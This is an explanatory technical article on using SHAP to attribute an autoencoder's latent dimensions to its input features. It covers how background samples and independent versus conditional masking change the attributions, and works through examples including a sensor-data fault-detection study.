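# Explaining an autoencoder's latent dimensions with SHAP: how background samples and masking change what the attributions mean

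## Autoencoders, Shapley values and the meaning of a hidden feature

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. People use these numbers in place of the original data to group records, plot them, or find unusual ones. The numbers have no labels, so an analyst has no direct way of knowing what each one stands for. SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a popular method for dividing a model's output among its input features. An analyst can run it on the compressing half of an autoencoder to see which features raise or lower each number.

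SHAP compares a model's output when a feature is present with its output when the feature is absent. An ordinary neural network cannot run with a feature absent, so some other value has to replace it. The choice of replacement is easy to overlook, but it can change how much credit each feature receives.

### Encoder, decoder and latent dimensions

The compressing half of the network is the encoder. It takes an input with M features and returns K numbers, where K is usually much smaller than M, and each of the K numbers is a latent dimension. The decoder takes the K numbers and returns M, an attempt at the original input. Training adjusts the two halves together to make the reconstruction loss small. This loss measures the gap between each input and its rebuilt version, averaged over the training data. The usual choice is the mean squared error, which for R training rows is

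L = (1/R) Σᵣ |xᵣ − decoder(encoder(xᵣ))|²

Michelucci (2022), in *An Introduction to Autoencoders*, compresses images of handwritten digits, each made of 784 pixel values, into different numbers of latent dimensions. With 16 dimensions, the reconstructed digits were imperfect but mostly legible. They were much better with 64, but with 8 the autoencoder reconstructed a 4 as a 9 and a 2 as something close to a 3.

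The loss measures only reconstruction error, so it doesn't directly encourage latent dimensions to be meaningful. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case. An encoder of unlimited capacity could number the training examples, and a matching decoder could turn each number back into its example. Reconstruction would be perfect, but the single latent dimension would be just a serial number. If the encoder and decoder are both linear and the loss is squared error, the best solution is equivalent to principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Even then, the latent dimensions as a group span the same space as the principal components, but individual dimensions may not match individual components. Most encoders in use are nonlinear, and few people could tell from the weights which inputs matter to which latent dimension.

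*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder, a common variant whose encoder returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent dimension. In training, the network draws the latent value at random as z = μ + σε, where ε is a standard normal random number, and passes it to the decoder. An extra term in the loss penalises means and standard deviations that stray from those of a standard normal distribution. The random draw complicates attribution because the same input yields a different z each time. The mean and standard deviation are fixed functions of the input, so either can serve as the output to explain, and the mean is the closer counterpart of an ordinary latent dimension.

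*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that are also called autoencoders but take a language model's internal activations as input. These activations are not human-readable features.

### Dividing the credit

SHAP divides credit using a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains the rule with a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees turn up. A set S of employees at work is called a coalition, and the value function v(S) gives the profit when that coalition is at work. The profit an employee adds on arriving depends on who is already there. For example, a second cook adds less than the first. Shapley therefore defined each employee's share of the full profit as the average amount they add over every order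 in which the staff could arrive.

With features in place of employees, the attribution to feature i out of M is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the jump in value when i joins S. The fraction in front is the share of all M! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

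φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1,2}) − v({2})]

The first half covers the order in which feature 1 joins the empty coalition ∅, and the second half covers the order in which it joins after feature 2. Swapping labels 1 and 2 gives φ₂.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider a model that multiplies its two inputs, x₁x₂, at the point (1, 1), with 0 replacing any hidden feature. Hiding either feature makes the product 0, so v(∅), v({1}) and v({2}) are all 0, while v({1,2}) is 1. Neither feature raises the output without the other, so they share it equally, each with a Shapley value of ½.

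Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Other researchers had already applied Shapley values to machine-learning models. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing explanation methods have the same additive form, a baseline plus one term per feature, and that Shapley values are the only terms of that form with a short list of desirable properties. They used SHAP to explain a model's prediction. When it is applied to an encoder, the output to explain is one latent dimension, so an encoder with K latent dimensions has K separate sets of attributions for every input.

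The properties matter because so much of the argument over SHAP appeals to them.

- The attributions sum to the value of the full coalition minus v(∅). For a model, that is the output for the input in question minus the baseline, which is the output with every feature hidden.
- Two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same credit (symmetry).
- If one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs (linearity).
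- A feature that never changes the value function, whichever coalition it joins, gets zero.

Shapley proved that no other rule has all four, and the proof, which Sarpong and Commey outline, is short. In a game whose value is 1 if every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise, players outside the group never change the value, so they get zero credit. The members are interchangeable and their credits sum to 1, so they get equal shares. Any value function with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines its attributions.

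The theorem takes the value function v as given, so it guarantees less about a model than people sometimes suppose. They most often misread the zero-credit property, which gives no credit to a feature that never changes v. Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi proposed a different requirement, that a feature gets no credit if it never changes the model's output. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing the two in their 2022 survey, because every Shapley explanation meets the first, but whether it meets the second depends on how v is built from the model.

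### What it means to hide a feature

Computing Shapley values requires evaluating the encoder with some inputs missing, but an encoder with M inputs needs M numbers every time it runs. Lundberg and Lee noted that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values. Training a separate network for every coalition of inputs would require 2ᴹ networks, nearly all of them different from the one being explained. The usual approach is to keep the encoder as it is and fill the masked inputs with substitute values.

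Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, surveyed 26 explanation methods and found that how a method removes features is a separate choice from how it summarises their influence. Some methods replace features with zeros, some blur parts of an image, and some draw replacements from a generative model. Any of these can be combined with Shapley's averaging, so a feature's Shapley value is fully specified only when the method for removing the other features is stated.

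Three ways of removing features matter most for SHAP. In the formulas below, f is one latent dimension as a function of the input, x is the input being explained, and S is the coalition of known features. "On S" means the positions of the known features, and "off S" means the positions of the hidden ones.

The simplest removal uses a single reference row b, such as all zeros or the average of each feature:

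v(S) = f(x on S, b off S)

This takes one run of the encoder per coalition and involves no estimation. Its weakness is that the attributions depend heavily on b, which can be arbitrary. Moving the reference in the multiplication example from (0, 0) to (1, 0) reduces feature 1's attribution from ½ to 0 and attributes the whole output to feature 2. Chen and colleagues give a more awkward case, a linear model with gender among its inputs. With zeros as the reference row, the same person's gender gets an attribution of either 0 or −10 from equivalent models, depending on which gender the data code as 0.

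Independent masking replaces the single row with a background, a set of n data rows b₁ to bₙ, and averages over them:

v(S) = (1/n) Σₖ f(x on S, bₖ off S)

The baseline is now the encoder's average output over the background. Because Shapley values are linear, the attributions are the average of the n sets of attributions that the rows would give one at a time. "Independent" here means that the hidden features are drawn independently of the known ones, since the same background rows are used whatever x contains. The hidden features keep their relations to one another because each row supplies all their values together. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) uses this method in its experiments, with 512 sampled replacement rows for each evaluation. The drawback is that some of the mixtures would almost never occur in the data. If a patient's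 height and weight are known and the body mass index is hidden, most background rows will supply an index that is inconsistent with the other two numbers.

Conditional masking avoids such mixtures by filling the hidden positions only with values that are likely given the known ones:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X = x on S ]

Here X is a random row from the data distribution, and the formula gives the encoder's expected output among rows that agree with x on every known feature. Such rows are hard to find. As Chen and colleagues point out, a dataset will hold very few people who are exactly 5.879 feet tall, and a coalition of several continuous features may match no row except x. So analysts have to estimate the conditional distribution, or the expectation itself, usually by fitting a second model.

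Independent masking is also called "marginal" or "interventional", and conditional masking is also called "observational". *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses "interventional" and "observational".

All three removals appear in the paper that introduced SHAP, as successive approximations. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation. To simplify the calculation, they then assumed that the features are independent, which reduces the conditional expectation to an average over many rows. They further assumed that the model is linear, which reduces that average to a single run with the removed features set to their averages. Each step is exact when its assumption holds. An encoder with nonlinear layers breaks the linearity assumption, and correlated inputs break the independence assumption. An autoencoder depends on correlated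 inputs, since it can compress data well only where some features carry information about others.

Independent and conditional masking agree when features are independent, because the known features then give no information about the hidden ones. Chen, Janizek and colleagues confirmed this on simulated data with the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃. At the point (1, 1, 1), with independent features of mean zero, both kinds of masking gave attributions of 1, 2 and 3. Even when features depend on one another, both give the average output when every feature is hidden and f(x) when every feature is known, provided the background represents the data fairly. They therefore divide the same total among the features, and any disagreement comes from coalitions in which only some features are known.

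### Two sensors

A very small encoder is enough to show the disagreement. Suppose two sensors on the same machine produce readings x₁ and x₂. Both are standardised, that is, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They follow a joint normal distribution with correlation 0.8, so that a high reading on one usually comes with a high reading on the other. The latent dimension under explanation is

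z = x₁

and the encoder ignores x₂ altogether. The choice of z is artificial. A linear autoencoder trained to the optimum on this data, with one latent dimension, would weight the two sensors equally and leave a squared reconstruction error of 0.2 per row, whereas the best decoder working from x₁ alone leaves 0.36. The advantage of z = x₁ is that nobody can dispute how it works.

Independent and conditional masking agree on most of the value function. With both readings hidden, each gives v(∅) = 0, the average of z. Once x₁ is known, z is known too, so v({1}) and v({1,2}) both equal x₁. The two methods can differ only on v({2}), the value assigned to z when the second sensor's reading is known and the first sensor's is hidden.

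## How SHAP is run on an encoder

An analyst determines a value such as v({2}) by choosing a masker, the part of the SHAP software that hides features and fills in replacement values. The software is a general-purpose Python library that needs only a masker and a function to explain. According to the SHAP documentation, the masker takes one row and a list of features to hide, and returns a set of filled-in rows. The library runs the function on those rows and averages the outputs to get v(S). It does this for many coalitions and combines the results into attributions. An encoder needs no special treatment because it is also a function, though it returns K numbers instead of one.

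### Detaching the encoder

The analyst first extracts the encoder from the trained autoencoder. The rows passed to the encoder need the same scaling as the training data.

The encoder must also be out of training mode, according to the SHAP documentation. Two common kinds of layer behave differently during training. Dropout switches off random units, so the same row gives a different output each time. Batch normalisation rescales each unit by the mean and spread of the current batch, so a row's latent values depend partly on which filled-in rows are in the same batch.

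A variational autoencoder has a further source of randomness, the draw z = μ + σε. Because ε averages zero, the attributions for a drawn z equal those for the mean μ on average, but they are noisier. Explaining μ directly avoids this noise, which can be large enough to matter. Suppose σ is 0.5 for every row and the background has 100 rows. Each v(S) is then an average of 100 draws, with a random error of about 0.5/√100 = 0.05. In the shortest run of the permutation method described below, an attribution is the average of two differences between such values, so its error is also about 0.05. A feature that the encoder ignores should get zero, but here it gets small random attributions, some positive and some negative. Rankings usually average the absolute values, so these errors do not cancel, and the ignored feature ends up with an apparent importance of about 0.04.

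### Background rows and the Independent masker

Next the analyst picks the background rows, usually from the training data. SHAP's Independent masker makes one filled-in row from each background row. Suppose the features are a fluid's temperature on entering a cooler, its temperature on leaving, and its pressure. The test row is (80, 75, 3), and the background has two rows, (60, 55, 2) and (90, 86, 4). If only the pressure is known, the masker returns (60, 55, 3) and (90, 86, 3). Each filled-in row takes both temperatures from the same background row, so the fluid still leaves a few degrees cooler than it entered. The masking removes only the relationship between the known pressure and the hidden temperatures.

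Shuffling every column separately is different from keeping background rows whole, but people sometimes confuse the two because of the word "independent". Separate shuffling could produce (60, 86, 3), in which the fluid leaves the cooler hotter than it went in. The source code of shapiq, another Python library for Shapley values, has a setting that keeps background rows whole. It is on by default, and turning it off shuffles each column separately.

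The choice makes no difference to a linear latent dimension, because v(S) then depends on the background only through the average of each column. With a nonlinear one, even the baseline can change. For the two standardised sensors with correlation 0.8, a latent dimension equal to x₁x₂ averages 0.8 over real rows but 0 when each column is shuffled separately. For z = x₁, the Independent masker computes v({2}) as the average of x₁ over the background, which is close to 0 regardless of the second sensor's value.

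The masker uses at most 100 background rows unless the analyst raises the limit. According to the SHAP documentation, if the analyst passes 5,000 rows, the library draws a sample of 100 and ignores the rest. For a long time it did this silently. Version 0.52.0, released on 28 May 2026, added a log message for such cases, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). The message is logged at the INFO level, which Python does not display by default, so an analyst can still miss it. A later release candidate, 0.53.0, moves the masking code to C++, and its change list includes no change in what the masker does.

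A hundred rows are often enough for the baseline. The baseline is an average, so if the rows are drawn at random, its error shrinks with the square root of their number. The error is typically about 10% of the latent dimension's standard deviation with 100 rows and about 3% with 1,000, which require ten times as much computation.

An analyst can also use independent masking without choosing it. SHAP's example notebook *Permutation explainer* passes a plain data table in place of a masker, and the library wraps the table in an Independent masker. Alternatives include the Partition masker, which respects a hierarchical structure in the data, according to the SHAP documentation, and the Impute masker, which estimates hidden values from the known ones.

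### The permutation explainer and its cost

After selecting a masker, the analyst chooses an explainer, the algorithm that estimates the Shapley values. An exact calculation has to evaluate every coalition of features, and 500 features form more than 10¹⁵⁰ coalitions. When a table has too many features for an exact calculation, SHAP defaults to the permutation explainer, which works with any model.

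SHAP's permutation explainer puts the features in a random order and adds them one at a time to the coalition (the set of unmasked features), recording how much the output changes at each step. It then repeats this in reverse order. A feature's attribution is the average of its two changes. The changes in each direction add up to the difference between the test row's output and the baseline, so the attributions do too, even after a single pass in each direction.

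The reverse pass also makes the result exact for many models. Suppose part of the output appears only when features A and B are both present. Whichever feature is added second gets all the credit for that part. This is B in one direction and A in the other, so each gets half on average, which is its Shapley value. According to the SHAP documentation, one forward-and-back pass is exact if the model has no interactions among more than two features. The result can be wrong when an effect needs three features, A, B and C. If the order is A, B, C, then C gets the credit going forward and A gets it going back, so the result is ½, 0 and ½ instead of ⅓ each. Averaging over more random orders reduces this error, and one of the library's interfaces uses ten by default. An encoder with several nonlinear layers will usually have interactions among three or more features, so a single pass is seldom exact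 for it.

The number of encoder runs grows with the number of features and background rows. *kernelshap*, an R package from ModelOriented, uses the same scheme, and according to its change log, one forward-and-back pass over M features uses 2M + 1 coalitions, or 1,001 for 500 features. Each coalition needs one encoder run per background row, so a single test row with 100 background rows takes 1,001 × 100 = 100,100 runs. Each run returns all the latent dimensions, so the total is the same for an encoder with 2 latent dimensions as for one with 64.

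Explaining 200 test rows this way takes about 20 million runs. An encoder with 500 inputs and layers of 128 and 64 units needs about 72,000 multiplications per run, so the whole job takes about 1.4 trillion, a modest amount of work for an ordinary computer. The library can also skip runs where a background row has the same values as the test row, which often happens when the data are mostly zeros. However, the default settings may not allow even one pass. A pass over 500 features needs 1,001 evaluations per test row, and Tessl's listing of the library's interface gives the permutation explainer's default limit as 500.

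Exact calculation is practical only for small inputs, and ModelOriented advises against it for more than ten features. With ten features and 100 background rows, exact calculation takes 102,200 encoder runs per test row, slightly more than one forward-and-back pass over 500 features needs.

The R package reports standard errors and stops when the estimates are precise enough. According to its change log, the Python library does neither. Python users can check how much the random orders matter by repeating the run with a different seed and comparing the results.

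### Kernel, deep and gradient explainers

The kernel explainer also works with any model. It samples coalitions, computes v(S) for each, and fits a linear regression that predicts v(S) from which features are in S. The fitted coefficients are the attributions. Lundberg and Lee showed that they equal the Shapley values if the regression covers every coalition and weights each one by

w(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

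where C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weights are largest for coalitions with very few features or nearly all of them, because these come closest to showing what one feature does by itself. The empty and full coalitions would get infinite weight, so the regression has to match them exactly.

Sampling the coalitions introduces one approximation. The default number of samples is twice the number of features plus 2,048, so explaining one test row with 500 features and 100 background rows takes 304,800 encoder runs. The regression's limit on features introduces another. According to the SHAP documentation, since version 0.47.0, released in March 2025, the regression keeps only ten features by default and gives the rest zero. For a latent dimension that draws on a hundred sensors, most of those zeros would result from this limit, so an analyst who wants a full ranking would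 need to raise it.

The deep explainer is faster because it uses the network's internal structure. It compares the activity of every unit on the test row with its activity on a background row, then passes the difference back layer by layer to the inputs. It repeats this for each background row and averages the results. This is straightforward for linear layers. At a nonlinear unit, the method divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input and applies that one ratio to everything that fed into the unit.

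A small example shows how the deep explainer's attributions can differ from the Shapley values. Suppose a unit outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. On the background row its input is −1. On the test row, feature A adds 1 and feature B adds 3, so the input rises from −1 to 3 and the output rises from 0 to 3. The deep explainer multiplies each feature's addition by the ratio of output change to input change, 3/4, which gives 0.75 for A and 2.25 for B. The Shapley values average each feature's contribution over both orders of adding them. If A is added first, it only brings the input up to 0, so A contributes 0 and B contributes 3. If B is added first, B contributes 2 and A contributes 1. The averages are 0.5 for A and 2.5 for B. Both methods give the same total of 3, so checking the total would not reveal the discrepancy.

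The gradient explainer uses expected gradients, a method that picks a random background row b and a random point on the straight line from b to the test row x. It measures how steeply the latent dimension changes with each feature at that point, and multiplies the slope by how far the feature moved. innsight's *Expected Gradients*, a documentation page for an R package, gives the formula, which for feature i is

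φᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, evaluated at b + α(x − b) ]

with α drawn evenly between 0 and 1. The SHAP version averages 200 such samples by default, and its attributions approach the right total only as the number of samples grows.

Even with unlimited samples, the result can differ from the Shapley values. Consider the output x₁²x₂ at the point (1, 1), with a single background row of zeros. The output is zero if either feature is zero, so their Shapley values are ½ each. At a point (α, α) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slope is 2α² for feature 1 and α² for feature 2, and averaging over α from 0 to 1 gives ⅔ and ⅓. According to the SHAP documentation, the underlying method gives values "a bit different" from SHAP values. Captum, a PyTorch interpretability library, has a version that also adds random noise to the input. According to its documentation, the method assumes independent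 features and a linear explanation model.

The two faster methods, the deep and gradient explainers, don't need more passes through the network as the number of features grows, but each needs a separate backward pass for every latent dimension. With 64 latent dimensions, the deep explainer needs about 6,400 backward passes per test row for 100 background rows, and the gradient explainer needs about 12,800 for its 200 samples. For a few hundred sensors, the permutation explainer is usually fast enough, and it is the safer choice because using more random orders brings its estimates as close to the Shapley values as the analyst wants. The faster methods become worthwhile with tens of thousands of inputs.

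### From attributions to a ranking

The explainer returns a three-dimensional array of test rows × features × latent dimensions, so 200 test rows, 500 features and 64 latent dimensions give 6.4 million attributions. For one test row and one latent dimension, the 500 attributions add up to that row's latent value minus the baseline for that dimension. This sum is worth checking because a mismatch often means the encoder was in training mode or the analyst mixed up the axes. The axes are easier to mix up in old code, because SHAP versions before 0.45.0 returned a list with one table per output.

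Millions of attributions are too many to read, so the usual next step is a beeswarm plot for one latent dimension. Each feature has a horizontal line of dots, one for each test row. A dot's horizontal position shows the attribution, and its colour normally shows whether the feature's value was high or low. If the high values are on the right and the low ones on the left, higher values of the feature tend to raise the latent dimension.

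To rank the features, analysts take the mean absolute SHAP value:

importance of feature i for latent dimension k = (1/N) Σⱼ |φⱼᵢₖ|

where j runs over the N test rows. Without the absolute value, a feature that raises the dimension by 0.3 in half the rows and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half would score zero. The ranking therefore shows how far a feature moves the latent dimension but not in which direction. Some analysts go on to average over all the latent dimensions to get one score per feature. Attributions are in the units of the latent dimension they explain, so dimensions with a wide spread count for more in this average.

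### A worked case: CLAIRE

Ghahramani and Zhou (2026) followed this procedure on industrial sensor data in *CLAIRE*, their system for detecting manufacturing faults. They trained an autoencoder with a loss that combined reconstruction error with terms for classifying the product, keeping the latent values compact, and discouraging overconfident predictions. They then discarded the decoder and trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to predict faults from the latent dimensions.

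The CLAIRE study used two public datasets. SECOM comes from a real semiconductor production line and has more than 500 sensor features, with a pass or fail result for each product. The Tennessee Eastman Process is a simulated chemical plant with 52 variables. On SECOM, CLAIRE reached an accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for a support vector machine trained on the raw sensor readings.

Ghahramani and Zhou wrapped the encoder as a standalone model with 64 latent dimensions for SECOM and 32 for Tennessee Eastman. They passed the first k training rows to the Independent masker as the background and explained the first m test rows. They call the background representative but don't report k or m. Their published procedure uses the masker's default limit, so the background would have had at most 100 rows. It also lets the library choose the explainer, which would normally be the permutation explainer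 for tables this wide.

They drew beeswarm plots for four of the SECOM latent dimensions, numbered 0, 5, 10 and 15. Feature 13 was among the strongest in all four. Features 5 and 4 joined it in dimension 0, features 5 and 61 in dimension 5, features 24 and 15 in dimension 10, and features 12, 88 and 80 in dimension 15. They then averaged the absolute values over all test rows and latent dimensions, which gave these ten top features for each dataset:

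| Rank | SECOM feature | Mean absolute SHAP value | Tennessee Eastman feature | Mean absolute SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.0380 | 17 | 0.1004 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.0368 | 49 | 0.0752 |
| 3 | 24 | 0.0356 | 51 | 0.0641 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.0286 | 50 | 0.0479 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.0282 | 12 | 0.0424 |
| 6 | 39 | 0.0267 | 16 | 0.0417 |
| 7 | 88 | 0.0264 | 6 | 0.0314 |
| 8 | 48 | 0.0262 | 45 | 0.0299 |
| 9 | 21 | 0.0260 | 10 | 0.0283 |
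| 10 | 80 | 0.0241 | 43 | 0.0264 |

The SECOM scores are close together, especially those ranked sixth to ninth, which differ by less than 0.001. The top feature is clearer for Tennessee Eastman, where feature 17 scores a third higher than the next feature.

Features can rank quite differently within a single latent dimension than they do overall. Feature 17 leads the overall Tennessee Eastman ranking, but in dimension 0 it scores 0.0593, behind feature 51 at 0.0821 and feature 16 at 0.0796. In SECOM, feature 13 scores 0.0801 in dimension 0 but 0.0283 in dimension 1, where feature 5 scores 0.0558. To learn what one latent dimension responds to, an analyst should therefore use the ranking for that dimension.

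Ghahramani and Zhou also compared attributions between faulty and successful products. In SECOM, features 13, 24 and 12 had consistently high values for products that the system classed as faulty, and they present this comparison as a way to identify the root causes of faults. When they plotted feature 13's attributions against its readings, the attributions generally rose with the reading and were mostly positive when feature 26 was also high. In a similar plot for Tennessee Eastman, feature 17's attributions were more negative when feature 18 was low. They interpret both patterns as interactions between pairs of sensors.

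### Gradient × input

Some researchers rank an encoder's inputs without any background rows. Zadeh Shirazi and Gomez (2026), in *Deep Learning‐Based Multimodal Fusion of Whole‐Slide Images and RNA Sequencing*, studied patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. One of their autoencoders compressed measurements of about 48,000 genes per patient into 30 latent dimensions. To find out which genes shaped those dimensions, they used gradient × input, which for gene g and latent dimension k is

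a = x_g × ∂z_k/∂x_g

This is the gene's value multiplied by the latent dimension's gradient with respect to that gene, evaluated at the patient's own data. They averaged the absolute values over the patients and then summed over the 30 dimensions. Summing ranks the genes in the same order as averaging, so this last step resembles the one in CLAIRE. They kept the 30 highest-ranked genes and plotted their activity in each of the two patient groups found by clustering.

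The method is attractive partly because it needs little compute. It takes one forward pass and 30 backward passes per patient. With 48,000 genes and 100 background rows, the permutation explainer would take about 9.6 million encoder runs per patient to go through the genes once forward and once in reverse.

Gradient × input has the drawback of relying on the slope at one point, which may be a poor guide to how the latent dimension changed from its baseline value. If a latent dimension equals x², gradient × input gives 2x², twice the output. If a gene has raised a latent dimension to a level where it no longer responds to that gene, the slope is close to zero, and so is the gene's attribution. Unlike SHAP values, gradient × input values therefore don't generally add up to the difference between an output and a baseline.

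Gradient × input also has an implicit reference point. For a linear encoder, it gives exactly the attributions that SHAP would give with a single reference row of zeros. Zadeh Shirazi and Gomez rescaled each gene so that its minimum was zero, so a gene gets an attribution of zero for any patient in whom it is at its minimum, however steeply the latent dimension depends on it.

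## The case for independent masking

The encoder in the two-sensor example computes z = x₁ and does not use the second sensor. Supporters of independent masking conclude that the second sensor should get no credit for z, however closely its readings follow the first sensor's. More generally, they hold that an explanation of an encoder should credit only the inputs it uses. Some defend this rule with an argument about causes and others with an argument about axioms.

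### Setting a value and observing one

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) starts from the difference between observing a value and setting it. If an engineer picks out the records in which the second sensor read high, the first sensor will usually have read high in those records too. If the engineer instead takes all the records and types a high number into the second column of each, the first column doesn't change. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work on causality the paper draws on, writes the second operation as do(X₂ = x₂) to distinguish it from conditioning on X₂ = x₂.

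To decide which operation SHAP needs, Janzing and colleagues separated two things that normally have the same value. One is the true feature, such as the temperature of the machine. The other is the input, which is the number in the encoder's slot for temperature. The true features can affect a latent dimension only through the inputs, and an analyst can overwrite any input without touching the machine. So to find out what a coalition of inputs contributes, the analyst sets those inputs to the values in x and lets the others vary as they usually do. Overwriting an input cuts its link to the machine, so its new value is no longer a clue to the hidden inputs, which keep their usual joint distribution. This gives

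E[ f(X) | do(X on S = x on S) ] = E[ f(x on S, X off S) ]

Independent masking uses the right-hand side as its value function and estimates the expectation by averaging over background rows. The intervention doesn't change the joint distribution of the hidden inputs, which is also a reason to take all the hidden values from the same background row.

The derivation doesn't assume that the features are independent, and it doesn't require knowing how temperature and pressure affect each other in the plant. The only causal fact it uses is that the inputs determine the output, which is true of any encoder. The attributions therefore describe causes within the encoder's computation, not in the plant.

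Janzing and colleagues argued that independent masking gives the right quantity, not just a convenient approximation, as Lundberg and Lee had treated it. They held that researchers who tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectation more accurately were making it worse. In a GitHub discussion thread titled *TreeSHAP is not exact*, one of SHAP's authors endorsed the causal justification and wrote that the software used the interventional method by default. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the most commonly used packages take this approach.

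In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) used the causal argument against conditional masking. With two features, conditional masking averages the attributions from two opposite causal models, one in which feature 1 influences feature 2 and one in which the reverse is true. An encoder's input slots don't influence each other, so Rozenfeld concluded that conditional masking treats correlation as causation. This is a good objection if an attribution is supposed to measure an input's effect. It has much less force against an analyst who only wants to know what a reading reveals about z, since that analyst makes no causal claim.

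### Features the encoder ignores

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reached a similar position without causal language. They argue from what they call the Dummy axiom, which requires that a feature get no credit if it never changes the model's output.

Independent masking always satisfies this axiom. For any coalition S and any background row, adding feature i to S changes the filled-in row in only one place, where the test row's value of i replaces the background row's value. If the encoder's output does not depend on i, it stays the same. This is true for every background row, so it is true for the average, and v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S). Every term in feature i's Shapley value is then zero. The proof works for any encoder and any background, even a badly chosen one.

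Conditional masking can violate the axiom. Janzing and colleagues give an example with two binary features, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal and take each value half the time. The model returns x₁. At the point (1, 1), independent masking attributes ½ to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Conditional masking attributes ¼ to each, because knowing that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is 1.

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in real data. They fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients with ten features each, and the model used only three: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood serum measurement. Conditional masking based on the training data gave nonzero attributions to the other seven, while masking with a single reference row gave them zero. They worried that in a fairness review, conditional attributions could make a model appear to use a feature that it was required to ignore and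 does ignore.

Another of their examples shows that conditional masking can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. The model is 100x + y, and the data are three equally common rows, (x, y) = (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 always raises the output by 1. At x = 1, however, conditional masking gives y an attribution of about +16.1 when y is 0 and about −7.9 when y is 1, because in these data y is 0 only when x is 1, so a low y is a sign of a high output. Independent masking gives −0.67 and +0.33. On a beeswarm plot of the conditional attributions, the low values of y would be on the right, so an analyst could easily conclude that y lowers the output.

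Sundararajan and Najmi also proved that, under some technical conditions, masking with a single reference row is the only method that satisfies Dummy, linearity, symmetry and two further axioms. The first is that a feature's units must not matter, so a temperature gets the same credit in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. The second is that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it must never lower its attribution. Averaging over a background is a slightly different method. It preserves most of these properties, including Dummy, but it preserves symmetry between two features only if the background treats them alike.

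### A linear latent dimension

For a linear latent dimension, independent masking has a simple exact solution. Let

f(x) = c + Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight on feature j, and let μⱼ be the mean of feature j over the background rows. Averaging a linear function over the background just replaces each hidden feature with its mean, so

v(S) = c + Σ(j in S) wⱼxⱼ + Σ(j not in S) wⱼμⱼ

When feature i joins the coalition, the term wᵢμᵢ becomes wᵢxᵢ and nothing else changes. The value therefore rises by wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), whichever features are already in S. A Shapley value is a weighted average of these rises, with weights that add up to 1, so

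φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

The SHAP documentation gives the same formula for the library's linear explainer. An analyst can calculate the attributions from the weights without sampling coalitions.

The formula uses only the background's means, not its spread or correlations, so 10,000 background rows give the same attributions as one row containing their averages. Raising the background mean of feature i by δ lowers that feature's attribution by wᵢδ for every test row. The sampling error of a small random background therefore shifts all of a feature's attributions by the same amount.

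The formula also makes it easier to interpret the usual ranking of features by mean absolute SHAP value. For a linear latent dimension, this value is the size of the feature's weight multiplied by the feature's average distance from the background mean. A sensor with a large weight can therefore rank low if its reading rarely changes.

Sundararajan and Najmi objected to this dependence on means. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂ and each feature is either 1 or 2. The first feature is 2 in 90% of rows and the second is 2 in 10%, so their means are 1.9 and 1.1. At the point (2, 2), the first feature gets 0.1 and the second gets 0.9, although the model treats them identically and their values are equal. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues replied that a value farther from its mean does more to move the output away from its average. Their reply is convincing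 if the baseline is the average output, because a value of 2 is common for the first feature and rare for the second.

Janzing and colleagues compared both kinds of masking with the linear formula wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which they treated as the correct answer. They used simulated, normally distributed data with three or ten features, and linear models fitted to randomly chosen features from a set of smartphone motion recordings. Independent masking was more accurate, and in the simulations it was most precise for features with a weight of zero. These experiments show that the two methods can differ noticeably in practice, but they can't show which is better, because independent masking yields that formula by definition.

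In the two-sensor example the weights are 1 and 0, and both means are 0. At x = (1, 1) the credit is therefore

φ₁ = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1

φ₂ = 0 × (1 − 0) = 0

The value function also gives the second sensor no credit under independent masking. Since v({2}) is 0, the second sensor adds nothing to the empty coalition, and it adds nothing to the first sensor either. The correlation of 0.8 doesn't enter the calculation, so the result would be the same with a correlation of 0 or 0.99. Conditional masking, by contrast, gives the second sensor part of the credit.

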